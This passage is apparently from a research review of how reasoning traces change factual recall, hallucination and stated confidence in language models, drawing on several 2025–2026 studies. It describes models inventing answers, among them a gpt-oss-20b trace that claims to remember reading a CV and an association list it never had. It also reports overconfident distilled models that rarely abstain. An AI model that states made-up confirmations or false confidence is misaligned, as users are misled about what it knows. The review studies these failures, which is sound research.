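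All the models except GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 were told to abstain when unsure. This instruction made a large difference for the small model Qwen3-8B. With reasoning on, its hallucination rate was 30% with the instruction and above 90% when Zhao and colleagues left it out. The reasoning trace seems to have helped the model follow the instruction, but not recall facts. Claude's prompt differed between the two modes, since only the reasoning version told it to use its whole token budget.

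Reasoning helped more on FRAMES, a test whose questions combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 14.6% to 64.9%, and Qwen3-8B's from 8.3% to 17.0%. Even a model that has learned both dates may need to write them down before it can connect them.

A test with very recent facts gave a less favorable result. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) asked 300 questions about *Minecraft* features chosen to be too new for the models' training data. Without retrieved documents, switching reasoning on made 8 of 13 models significantly less likely to respond that they lacked the answer, and none more likely. The average fall was 14 percentage points. When models stopped giving this response, they mostly denied that the feature existed instead.

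One of the questions asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides, and the answer is 4. Qwen3 32B, with reasoning on and some older wiki pages to read, replied that this was not a recognized item and so would provide 0. Thakur and colleagues count such a denial as a failure because the model can't know that nobody has added the item since its training. Their finding about reasoning changes if denials count as abstentions. Jung and Gonen used invented terms, for which "that doesn't exist" would have been the right reply, so a model whose reasoning leads it to deny that things exist could do better on their test and worse on Thakur and colleagues' test.

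### How a trace can bring out a stored fact

A question like "Who was the tenth king of Nepal?" has no steps to work through, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation by changing the contents of the reasoning trace. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sets of 1,000 questions, one of which was SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up subset of SimpleQA.

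The first experiment replaced the reasoning trace with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The filler contains no information, but each extra token gives the model more computation before it answers. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 20.6% with reasoning off, 26.2% with the filler and about 28% with a real trace. On EntityQuestions it was 45.7%, 55.4% and about 57%. Most of the gain in single-answer accuracy therefore came without meaningful reasoning. Part of that gain may come from being in reasoning mode, but repeating the phrase worked better than writing it once, so the extra computation also helped.

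On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit of filler text increased up to about 2,000 tokens, then declined steadily as the filler grew to 16,000.

The second experiment tested whether the content of the trace also matters. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the related facts from the model's trace, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the remaining list to the same model with reasoning off. This worked much better than filler of similar length. In the Nepal example, the model with reasoning off named Jitari Malla. It correctly named Birendra when given a list of the first nine kings, but named the seventh king when given filler instead.

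The team mainly measured the chance that at least one of up to 100 sampled answers was right. Reasoning nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score on SimpleQA Verified by this measure. The measure is generous for questions about years, because 100 varied guesses will often include the right one, and it doesn't measure how many of the other 99 were wrong.

A second study makes lucky variety a less likely explanation. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to reason gave a higher share of right answers to the same question with reasoning on. They also tried to separate facts a model lacks from facts it fails to recall. For each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they gave the model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears. They counted the fact as stored if the model supplied the missing name or date in more than half of its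 attempts. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse.

Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts they did not appear to have stored. The gains were largest for facts from rarely visited pages. In Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning raised recall of stored facts by 20 points for the least visited pages and 11 points for the most visited.

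Smaller reasoning models can also benefit from reasoning. Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested three of them on TriviaQA and Natural Questions in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with reasoning off and then on, and includes competition mathematics for comparison.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
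| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2 → 60.1 | 24.6 → 30.7 | 25.9 → 80.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4 → 55.1 | 23.1 → 28.0 | 71.6 → 85.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8 → 12.7 | 6.8 → 7.4 | 65.5 → 64.9 |

With reasoning on, the distilled model gained less than a point on either factual test. It may have few facts to recover, or it may have worked through the problems in its answers when Ma and Hewitt switched reasoning off by supplying an empty trace. The second explanation would also account for its unchanged mathematics score, which is suspicious for a model trained on long mathematical traces. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about distillation.

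The researchers also trained gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers. Its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, while its average trace grew only from 94 to 107 tokens. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance. The training apparently improved recall of better-known facts and did little for obscure ones. The training did not penalize wrong answers, and the paper reports no abstentions, so the model may also have learned to guess more.

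### Right answers that reasoning overturns

Reasoning can raise a model's overall accuracy even when it makes the model miss many questions it got right with reasoning off. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* reports both the gains and the losses for five sizes of Qwen3 on TriviaQA. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives the losses as a share of the questions the model got right with reasoning off.

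| Parameters | Right with reasoning off | Wrong, then right with reasoning | Right, then wrong with reasoning | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 24.7 | 12.3 | 5.4 | 22 |
| 4 billion | 39.8 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 15 |
| 8 billion | 52.2 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 14 |
| 14 billion | 59.1 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 11 |
| 32 billion | 61.2 | 10.2 | 6.3 | 10 |

The 32B model's net gain from reasoning is the same 4.0 points that Yao and colleagues found. The model got about ten questions per 100 right only with reasoning and six right only without it. The smallest model lost more than a fifth of its right answers with reasoning. On PopQA, its gains and losses were equal, at 4.1% each. On grade-school mathematics, no model size lost more than 2%.

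In one example, the model correctly answers that Australia administers Christmas Island when reasoning is off. With reasoning on, it confuses the island with British territories and names the United Kingdom. Reasoning traces for other questions that it answered correctly only with reasoning off contain phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". Rechecking can catch a mistake in mathematics because the model can compare its work with the problem, but on these factual questions it can only check an answer against its own memory.

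The paper calls these losses "thinking-induced hallucination", but it grades responses with no answer as incorrect. Some of the lost answers may therefore be abstentions, which Qwen3-8B produced far more often with reasoning on in tests by Zhao and colleagues. Sampling also contributes, because a model that is right 70% of the time will sometimes switch from a right answer to a wrong one between two runs in the same mode. The paper does not report how often this happens.

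Its remedy, MARGO, changes the group of responses that reinforcement learning compares. For each question, the model writes six responses with a reasoning trace and two without. A right answer earns 1 and any other answer earns −1, with a small bonus for correct formatting. If all six traces end in the United Kingdom and both direct answers give the correct answer, Australia, the mean reward without the bonus is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each wrong response therefore scores −0.58 and each right one +1.73. Eight wrong traces would have given no signal, because their rewards would all be equal.

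For training, the researchers used the TriviaQA questions on which each model's two modes clearly differed.

| Model | Reasoning on, before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MARGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.8 | 23.3 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.6 | 27.9 | 29.6 |

These figures are average percentages of correct answers on six factual tests. Mathematics scores did not fall. The gain depended on choosing the questions carefully, since the same number of randomly chosen questions hardly helped Qwen3-4B. Results on the hardest questions were uneven. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 4.6% to 9.0% on SimpleQA Verified but by only 0.8 points on the full SimpleQA.

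MARGO works, but the reason is less clear. According to the paper, direct answers provide a reference point that lowers the score of all traces on questions where reasoning hurts. But the prompt determines whether the model reasons, and in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, shifting every trace's score by the same amount has no effect on the average update. The benefit may come from how the scores are scaled, or from practice at direct answers that carries over to reasoning. MARGO also doesn't encourage abstention, because "I don't know" gets the same −1 as a false answer. It makes the models more accurate, but no one has tested whether they invent less when they lack a fact.

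### Longer traces in 14 models

To study length, Zhao and colleagues left reasoning on in 14 models and made them do more of it. Besides SimpleQA and FRAMES, they used 600 questions from FACTS Parametric, which resemble ordinary searches, such as "highest hockey stadium in india". The way of lengthening the trace depended on the model:

- OpenAI's five models and Grok-3 mini have an effort setting, which the team raised from low to high.
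- Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 accept a budget of reasoning tokens.
- With three R1-distilled models and two Qwen3 models, the team inserted the word "Wait" up to 12 times when the model tried to stop.

Longer reasoning rarely improved accuracy. At high effort, o4-mini generated more than eight times as many reasoning tokens as at low effort, but its accuracy barely changed on any test. The main exceptions were the Gemini models, which had often used up smaller token budgets before they finished reasoning. For example, one question asks who would have been Britain's prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With a budget of 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out only her new birth year, 1958, and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512, it worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson.

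Hallucination rates changed more, and not always in the same direction. These are the SimpleQA results for the seven models with a clear change.

| Model | Method | Change in hallucination rate, points |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Effort setting | +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | Effort setting | more than +15 |
| o3-mini | Effort setting | +12 |
| GPT-5 | Effort setting | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Token budget | more than +5 |
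| Grok-3 mini | Effort setting | −4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Inserted "Wait" | more than −12 |

The other seven models, including o4-mini and the other two distilled ones, showed no consistent trend. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B improved as its average trace grew from 530 to 1,580 tokens, though it still gave more wrong answers than the distilled Llama-8B or Qwen3-8B.

Most of these changes come from shifts in how often the models answered. Zhao and colleagues looked at the questions that gpt-oss-20b got wrong at high effort but not at low effort, and found that it had declined to answer 95.0% of them at low effort. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 88.8% of the errors that disappeared with longer reasoning became abstentions rather than right answers.

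The 95% figure is less informative than it looks. A model that gets only a few percent of SimpleQA right has hardly any right answers that could become wrong, so nearly every new error has to replace an abstention. The gpt-oss-20b results are better evidence. Its wrong answers rose by 25 per 100 questions while its accuracy showed no consistent trend, so its abstentions must have fallen by about as much.

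Such a rise is possible only if the model was declining many questions to begin with. When they were not invited to say "I don't know", o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had hallucination rates above 70% on SimpleQA, so longer reasoning had less room to raise them. Hallucination rates did not fall consistently with longer reasoning for any of the four models in that test.

Forcing a model to keep reasoning can lower its accuracy even when the task doesn't require recalling facts. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) inserted "Wait" into the traces of three R1-distilled models on mathematics problems. In one case, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. The model's answers became more varied as the trace grew, which they suggest helps at first and then hurts. Some of this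 method's effect on distilled models may therefore have nothing to do with factual recall.

Several short traces may be a better use of the same computation than one long trace. Ghosal and colleagues found that a majority vote over independent traces was up to about 20% more accurate in mathematics. When Zhao and colleagues used voting on factual questions, with 15 traces instead of one, accuracy hardly changed in most models, but R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gave over 15 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, nearly all replaced by abstentions. This is probably because guesses tend to differ, whereas every "I don't know" counts as the same answer.

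### From a guess to a firm answer

Some of gpt-oss-20b's traces suggest how longer reasoning can turn an abstention into a false answer. One SimpleQA question asks what year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of the AAAI, an association for artificial intelligence researchers. The correct answer is 1993.

At low effort the model tries 2011, 2012 and 2014, notes that it is uncertain, and answers "I don't know". At high effort it tries 2008 and 2004, then suggests "maybe in 2005". It then produces a sentence giving 2005 that it claims to remember reading. It suggests that his CV might list the fellowship under 2005, and a few lines later it claims to recall his name on the association's list for that year. It ends up "fairly sure" and answers 2005. It also states that the association named its first fellows in 2001, which would rule out the right answer.

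The model had no CV or list to consult, so each apparent confirmation came from the same parameters as the original guess. It was also influenced by the trace, in which "2005" already appeared many times. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for evidence for what they already believe.

One FRAMES question asks for the main villain of a game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* released ten years earlier. The model wrongly assumes that *Wonderlands* came out in 2024. Late in a very long trace, it considers the right pair of games, from 2012 and 2022, but rejects that pair and returns to its first choice. It then answers "The Ark", an alien spaceship it made up as the villain. At low effort, it had abstained on this question too.

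To see whether the pattern was general, Zhao and colleagues located where the final wrong answer first appeared in each trace. On SimpleQA, it first appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort, and it recurred more often in the longer traces. They conclude that wrong answers appear earlier with more reasoning, but this is true only relative to the length of the trace. If a low-effort trace has 100 tokens, the wrong answer first appears at about token 46. In a high-effort trace eight times as long, it would first appear later, at about token 138, with much more text after it.

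The team also looked only at wrong answers. A model might repeat right answers just as often, in which case repetition would be a normal feature of long traces and not a sign of bias. The examples make the explanation plausible, but they don't show how many of the extra errors it accounts for.

A longer trace has more chances to include a false statement, and traces with false statements more often end in wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 100 traces per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a model with web search check each recalled fact. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the traces with only true facts led to the right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces for the same question. A difference remained, but it doesn't prove that the false facts caused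 the wrong answers.

### What more reasoning can't add

Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why accuracy levels off. Let $A$ be the correct answer to a question, $M$ the trained model, $T$ everything the model writes while reasoning, and $R$ its final answer. The mutual information $I(A;M)$ measures, in bits, how much the model's parameters reveal about the answer. Without an outside source such as a search engine, $T$ depends on $A$ only through $M$, and $R$ depends on it only through $T$. A standard result, the data-processing inequality, then gives

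$$I(A;R) \leq I(A;T) \leq I(A;M)$$

The final answer can't contain more information about the truth than the model had before it started. Another standard result, Fano's inequality, converts this into a limit on accuracy. If there are $m$ equally likely answers, then

$$\text{accuracy} \leq \frac{I(A;M) + 1}{\log_2 m}$$

Suppose the question is who taught the invented composer Halvard Brekke, and 1,024 names are equally plausible, so that $\log_2 m$ is 10. If the model has stored nothing about him, its accuracy can be at most $1/10$, or 10%. If training has left it with an average of 4 bits about questions of this kind, the limit is 50%. (The limit is loose. A blind guess would be right only 0.1% of the time, and a model that had fully learned 40% of the answers, which also averages 4 bits, would get about 40% right.)

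Every attempted answer is either right or wrong, so the hallucination rate must be at least the attempt rate minus this limit.

| Stored information | Highest possible accuracy | Minimum wrong, if it answers 100% | Minimum wrong, if it answers 60% | Minimum wrong, if it answers 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 10% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 4 bits | 50% | 50% | 10% | 0% |

If longer reasoning leads the model with no stored information to answer 60% of such questions instead of 20%, the minimum rises from 10% to 50%. But the mathematics does not imply that longer reasoning will have this effect. It is equally compatible with a model that abstains more after reasoning for longer, as R1-Distill-Qwen-14B did. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat the change in attempts as something they observed rather than derived.

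The bound also applies to a trace of any length, including none, and a model can be far below its limit with reasoning off, so the bound doesn't imply that reasoning is useless. The team didn't measure how many bits any real model has stored about these questions, so we can't conclude from the bound that a particular model has reached its limit.

### Stored facts and missing ones

The evidence that reasoning helps recall is compatible with the evidence that longer reasoning adds errors, because the two concern different facts. GPT-5 doubled its correct answers on SimpleQA when it reasoned for an average of 477 tokens, presumably because it had stored many facts that it couldn't recall immediately. Using about ten times as many tokens didn't change its combined score for accuracy and reliability. Qwen3-8B reasoned for an average of 618 tokens and showed no measurable improvement in recall.

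Model size probably explains much of this difference. Calderon and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 3 models and found that the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. Reasoning could therefore help the small model recall at most about 15% of the facts, apart from a few it might infer, compared with up to 77% for the large one. These are fairly prominent Wikipedia facts, so the small model would have even less to recover on SimpleQA.

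Calderon and colleagues leave abstentions out of their scores, while Zhao and colleagues count abstentions but don't test which facts each model has stored. A study that counted abstentions and tested stored knowledge could show how many of the new errors in long traces concern facts the model never stored, and how many concern facts a shorter trace would have recovered.

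## Does reasoning make stated confidence more reliable?

In models with about 32 billion parameters, reasoning usually makes stated confidence more reliable on questions of moderate difficulty. On obscure facts, models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 are still badly overconfident, and they abstain far less often than comparable instruct models. There is less evidence for models under 10 billion parameters, and most of it is unfavorable.

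### Stated confidence, agreement and abstention

Suppose a user asks a model ten times when the invented composer Halvard Brekke finished his second string quartet. The model never abstains. It answers 1934 seven times and the correct year, 1931, three times, each with a stated confidence of 95%. The stated confidence in 1934 is therefore 95%, but only 70% of the answers give that year.

A model's stated confidence, its decision to answer, and the agreement among its repeated responses can change independently. For example, a model can state a confidence of 30% and still answer, and it can give the same false year ten times out of ten. Stated confidence takes the least compute to measure because it needs only one response, while agreement needs several.

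*Read Your Own Mind* (2025) suggests that repeated sampling works for estimating confidence because it uses extra computation to explore the answers a model might give, and that a long reasoning trace may do the same within a single response. For example, a model that has written down three plausible years for an event has some basis for stating low confidence in its answer.

### Three measures of calibration

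Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, usually ten, and compare each group's average confidence with its share of right answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m \rvert$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $n$ is the total. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ in each answer and the outcome $c_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

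$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random confidence gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Lower is better for the other two measures.

Suppose three models each answer ten questions and get five right. Model A states 90% confidence in five answers, three of which are right, and 60% in the other five, two of which are right. Model B states 50% for every answer. Model C states 95% for its right answers and 85% for its wrong ones.

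| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.305 | 0.60 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.363 | 1.00 |

For model A, the ECE is half of the 30-point gap in the first group plus half of the 20-point gap in the second, or 25 points. Its five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 9 pairs and ties in 12. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 15/25, or 0.6.

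A low calibration error is not enough to make stated confidence useful. Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Model C is extremely overconfident, but a user who knew how its confidence related to its accuracy could reject every answer stated with less than 90% confidence without losing any correct ones. The ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, so readers can catch some errors in published figures.

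### Better calibration at 32 billion parameters

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the most favorable evidence. It compares six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with versions that don't use long reasoning. Two of the six datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA (the unambiguous part of Natural Questions), test factual knowledge. The other four are mathematical and non-mathematical subsets of two difficult multiple-choice tests, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro. Each model answered 1,000 questions per dataset and chose one of ten confidence levels for each answer, from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%).

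Yoon and colleagues report that reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. That count is uncertain because their tables give identical figures for two models, QwQ and Qwen3 with reasoning on, across all six datasets. Without those two, 24 comparisons remain, and the reasoning model does better on all three measures in 20 of them. The paper's count omits one of the four exceptions, the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro, where R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a worse ECE than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (0.105 against 0.094).

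The next table gives the factual results for three pairs, with the instruct model first and the reasoning model second.

| Pair and test | Right, % | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill-Qwen, TriviaQA | 71.8 → 72.7 | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.176 → 0.157 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1, TriviaQA | 81.4 → 82.4 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.137 → 0.120 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| EXAONE-3.5 and EXAONE-Deep, TriviaQA | 71.5 → 68.7 | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.178 → 0.175 | 0.749 → 0.763 |
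| Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill-Qwen, NonambigQA | 51.7 → 49.1 | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.303 → 0.241 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1, NonambigQA | 64.0 → 57.0 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.269 → 0.251 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 and EXAONE-Deep, NonambigQA | 51.1 → 45.2 | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.302 → 0.289 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

Greater accuracy can't explain these gains, since four of the six reasoning models were less accurate. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chose one of the two highest confidence levels for more than 80% of its answers. The distilled model used a wider range, and above 60% its confidence closely matched its accuracy, but it rarely stated less than 55%. Its AUROC was only slightly higher than the instruct model's, so its confidence was mostly just lower overall and only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

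The size of the improvement also depends on how researchers ask for the confidence.

| Form of the stated confidence | TriviaQA ECE, instruct → distilled | NonambigQA ECE, instruct → distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Ten levels with words and probabilities | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.297 → 0.195 |
| Words only | 0.099 → 0.059 | 0.259 → 0.219 |
| A bare probability | 0.195 → 0.184 | 0.374 → 0.380 |

When the models had to give a bare probability, the distilled model's advantage almost disappeared on TriviaQA and reversed slightly on NonambigQA, though its AUROC was still higher on both. Yoon and colleagues also repeated the original ten-level test on five new samples of TriviaQA questions. The average error was 0.100 for the instruct model and 0.051 for the distilled one. The improvement on this test is therefore real, but the error probably falls by closer to half than the two-thirds in the main result.

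### Alternatives and backtracking

To find out which parts of the trace matter, the researchers edited R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces and had the model state its answer and confidence again. GPT-4.1 rewrote the traces in two of the conditions, and the researchers checked 100 examples from each. The TriviaQA results follow.

| Trace | Right, % | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7 | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
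| No explicit reasoning about confidence | 72.2 | 0.063 | 0.166 | 0.763 |
| No hedging phrases | 72.6 | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.837 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 73.1 | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 69.7 | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.689 |

Removing alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning trace almost quadrupled the calibration error without reducing accuracy. The model then stated its confidence based on a trace that contained only the steps supporting its final answer. This is good evidence that the model uses rejected alternatives when it states its confidence. It doesn't show that a trace that never contained alternatives would be as misleading, since the model may have been right to consider none on an easy question.

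Without hedging phrases such as "I think", the model became more overconfident, but its stated confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It almost always gave a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and its answers at 95% were generally right. Hedges seem to lower its confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

Some reasoning models rarely assessed their own confidence unless the researchers added a sentence to start them off. The second row of the table suggests that the added sentence explains little of the improvement.

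Models can make these gains without being trained to reason. Yoon and colleagues gave three instruct models three example reasoning traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to imitate. On TriviaQA, GLM-4's calibration error fell from 0.150 to 0.029, Qwen2.5's from 0.135 to 0.091 and EXAONE-3.5's from 0.118 to 0.096.

Yoon and colleagues forced reasoning models to continue by adding "Wait" to their traces, but this did not consistently improve calibration. They also compared models of several sizes on NonambigQA and found that the improvement over non-reasoning versions was smaller in smaller models. A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters is therefore likely to show less improvement than they found at 32 billion.

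### Overconfidence on obscure questions

TriviaQA is easy enough that a 32-billion-parameter model gets most answers right. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested the same distilled model on SimpleQA and got a less favorable result. They also tested a 14-billion-parameter version and two models that other developers had made by training the distilled models further with reinforcement learning, DeepCoder on coding problems and Skywork-OR1 on mathematics. The abstention counts combine SimpleQA with FreshQA, a second factual test.

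| Model | Right on SimpleQA, % | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC | Abstentions on both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 6.0 | 0.625 | 0.622 | 1,136 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.7 | 0.719 | 0.613 | 102 |
| DeepCoder-14B | 5.3 | 0.705 | 0.632 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 5.3 | 0.623 | 0.615 | 2,492 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 7.3 | 0.702 | 0.611 | 76 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 6.8 | 0.624 | 0.615 | 63 |
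| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.4 | 0.515 | 0.695 | 480 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.7 | 0.324 | 0.705 | 81 |

The distilled models had higher calibration errors than the instruct models at both sizes. Their high stated confidence increases calibration error much more here than on TriviaQA. A model that never states less than 55% confidence and is right 7% of the time must have a calibration error of at least 0.48. R1, which has far more factual knowledge than the distilled models, was much better calibrated than V3.

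The distilled 14B model abstained 91% less often than the instruct model, and the distilled 32B model 97% less often. At 14B, right answers also fell on both tests, so wrong answers replaced all of the roughly 1,000 lost abstentions. At 32B, distillation added about 85 right answers on SimpleQA but removed 2,416 abstentions, so wrong answers replaced more than 2,000 of them.

This is direct evidence that the distilled models invent more answers, which the accuracy figures from Yao and colleagues couldn't provide. But DeepSeek's Qwen students may never have learned to abstain, rather than losing the habit during distillation, because they started from base models and not from the instruct models that Qwen had trained to abstain. Later reinforcement learning lowered the 32B model's calibration error but did not restore abstentions.

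The drop in abstentions also complicates the calibration comparison, because Zeng and colleagues measured calibration only on attempted questions. The distilled models attempted many questions that the instruct models had declined, probably including some of the hardest. If all the declined questions came from SimpleQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was right on about 12.5% of its attempts, compared with about 7.4% for the distilled model. Lower accuracy could explain up to about two thirds of the rise in calibration error at 32B, but only about a quarter at 14B, so most of the increase in the smaller model seems to come from higher stated confidence.

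Reasoning training improved calibration on harder reasoning tasks. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, the calibration error was 0.469 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 0.244 for the distilled 14B model. A developer who checked calibration only on such tasks would miss the problem with obscure facts.

### Why agreement can get worse

Yao and colleagues measured calibration from repeated answers instead of asking models to state their confidence. They had each model answer every TriviaQA question ten times, took the most common answer, and used the share of attempts that gave it as the model's confidence. If a model gave the same year in seven of ten attempts, its confidence in that answer was 70%.

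| Reasoning model | Training | ECE without reasoning training | ECE with reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.146 | 0.120 |
| DeepMath-Zero, 7B | Reinforcement learning alone | 0.114 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3-14B | Distillation | 0.110 | 0.183 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation | 0.112 | 0.127 |

Calibration based on agreement between repeated answers became worse in both distilled models, though only slightly in the R1 student. This is compatible with the better results for stated confidence. Suppose a model gives the same answer in all ten attempts at every question and is right on 70% of the questions. Agreement is always 100%, so its calibration error is 0.30. If the model states 70% confidence each time, the calibration error of its stated confidence is zero.

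The two studies also use different baselines. Yao and colleagues mostly compare reasoning models with base models, while Yoon and colleagues use instruct models or the same model with reasoning off. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, cite earlier work in which pretrained models had well-calibrated word probabilities and later training on human preferences made the calibration worse. A distilled model could therefore be worse calibrated than its base model but better calibrated than an instruct model from the same family. Yao's and Yoon's studies also tested different sizes of distilled Qwen model. Testing both signals on the same base, instruct and distilled models would show how much each difference contributes.

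Yao and colleagues also tried to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer would be right, which could show whether the model still represents uncertainty that it doesn't state. However, nearly all the accuracies they report for this predictor are identical to the models' ordinary TriviaQA scores. One is 15.5% on a yes-or-no task, which would mean that reversing every prediction made the predictor right 84.5% of the time. The table probably contains the wrong numbers, so it is not evidence that reasoning training destroyed the model's internal representation of uncertainty.

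### Does confidence rise with longer reasoning?

Mei and colleagues tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The tests included SimpleQA and four benchmarks of science, general knowledge and reasoning. The models became more overconfident as they reasoned more, especially on questions they got wrong. Many wrong answers had a stated confidence above 85%.

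This is compatible with the improvement that Yoon and colleagues found, because they compared models that reason at length with models that don't, while Mei and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in models that already reason. A first look at the alternatives can lower unjustified confidence, but a longer trace can also repeat a guess until it seems confirmed, as in gpt-oss-20b's traces.

Mei and colleagues also tested a second pass, with instructions to look for flaws in the first reasoning trace. One question asked when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from Richard Serra. The first response gave 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct answer is 1969. The second response described the first trace as relying on "inexact biographical guesses" and lowered the confidence to 20%.

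A second pass in which the models were told to find flaws improved calibration in o3-mini and R1 but made it worse in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Such an instruction may lower confidence in every answer, which reduces calibration error on a test where most answers are wrong, even if the models don't recognize their mistakes. An increase in AUROC would be better evidence that the second pass separated right answers from wrong ones, but the main measures in the paper were calibration error and accuracy.

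In a smaller study, *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) claim that the same upward drift occurs in an 8-billion-parameter model. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B, an instruct model, to use four different amounts of reasoning on 47 trick questions, and tested Llama-3.3-70B only without reasoning. Only 574 of the 1,368 responses were usable, and the rest may well have included many in which the model was unsure.

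The published figures can't all be right if they come from the same responses, because calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Without reasoning, the 8B model's average confidence was 49 points above its accuracy, yet its reported calibration error was only 0.044. With the most reasoning, the gap was 24.5 points and the reported error was 0.015.

Contrary to the paper's claim, overconfidence fell by half, because average confidence rose only slightly, from about 95% to 98%, while accuracy rose from 46% to 74%. Hiremath and Hiremath also offer a mathematical explanation for the drift, but it assumes that a model settles on its first idea and that further reasoning can't correct it. The rise in accuracy shows that this assumption doesn't hold for many of their questions.

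### Models under 10 billion parameters

The most useful results for small models come from *CALIBER*, in which Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to state their confidence before the reasoning trace and again after the answer. They first taught every version the same output format, then did the main training on mathematics problems with numerical answers.

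The first confidence should predict how often the model will solve the problem, and the second whether this particular answer is right. If the model solves a problem in 8 of 32 attempts, the target before reasoning is 25% every time. After reasoning, the target is 100% for the 8 right answers and 0% for the 24 wrong ones. Besides rewards for a right answer and correct formatting, each response earns

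$$\left[1 - (p_{\text{before}} - s)^2\right] + \left[1 - (p_{\text{after}} - c)^2\right]$$

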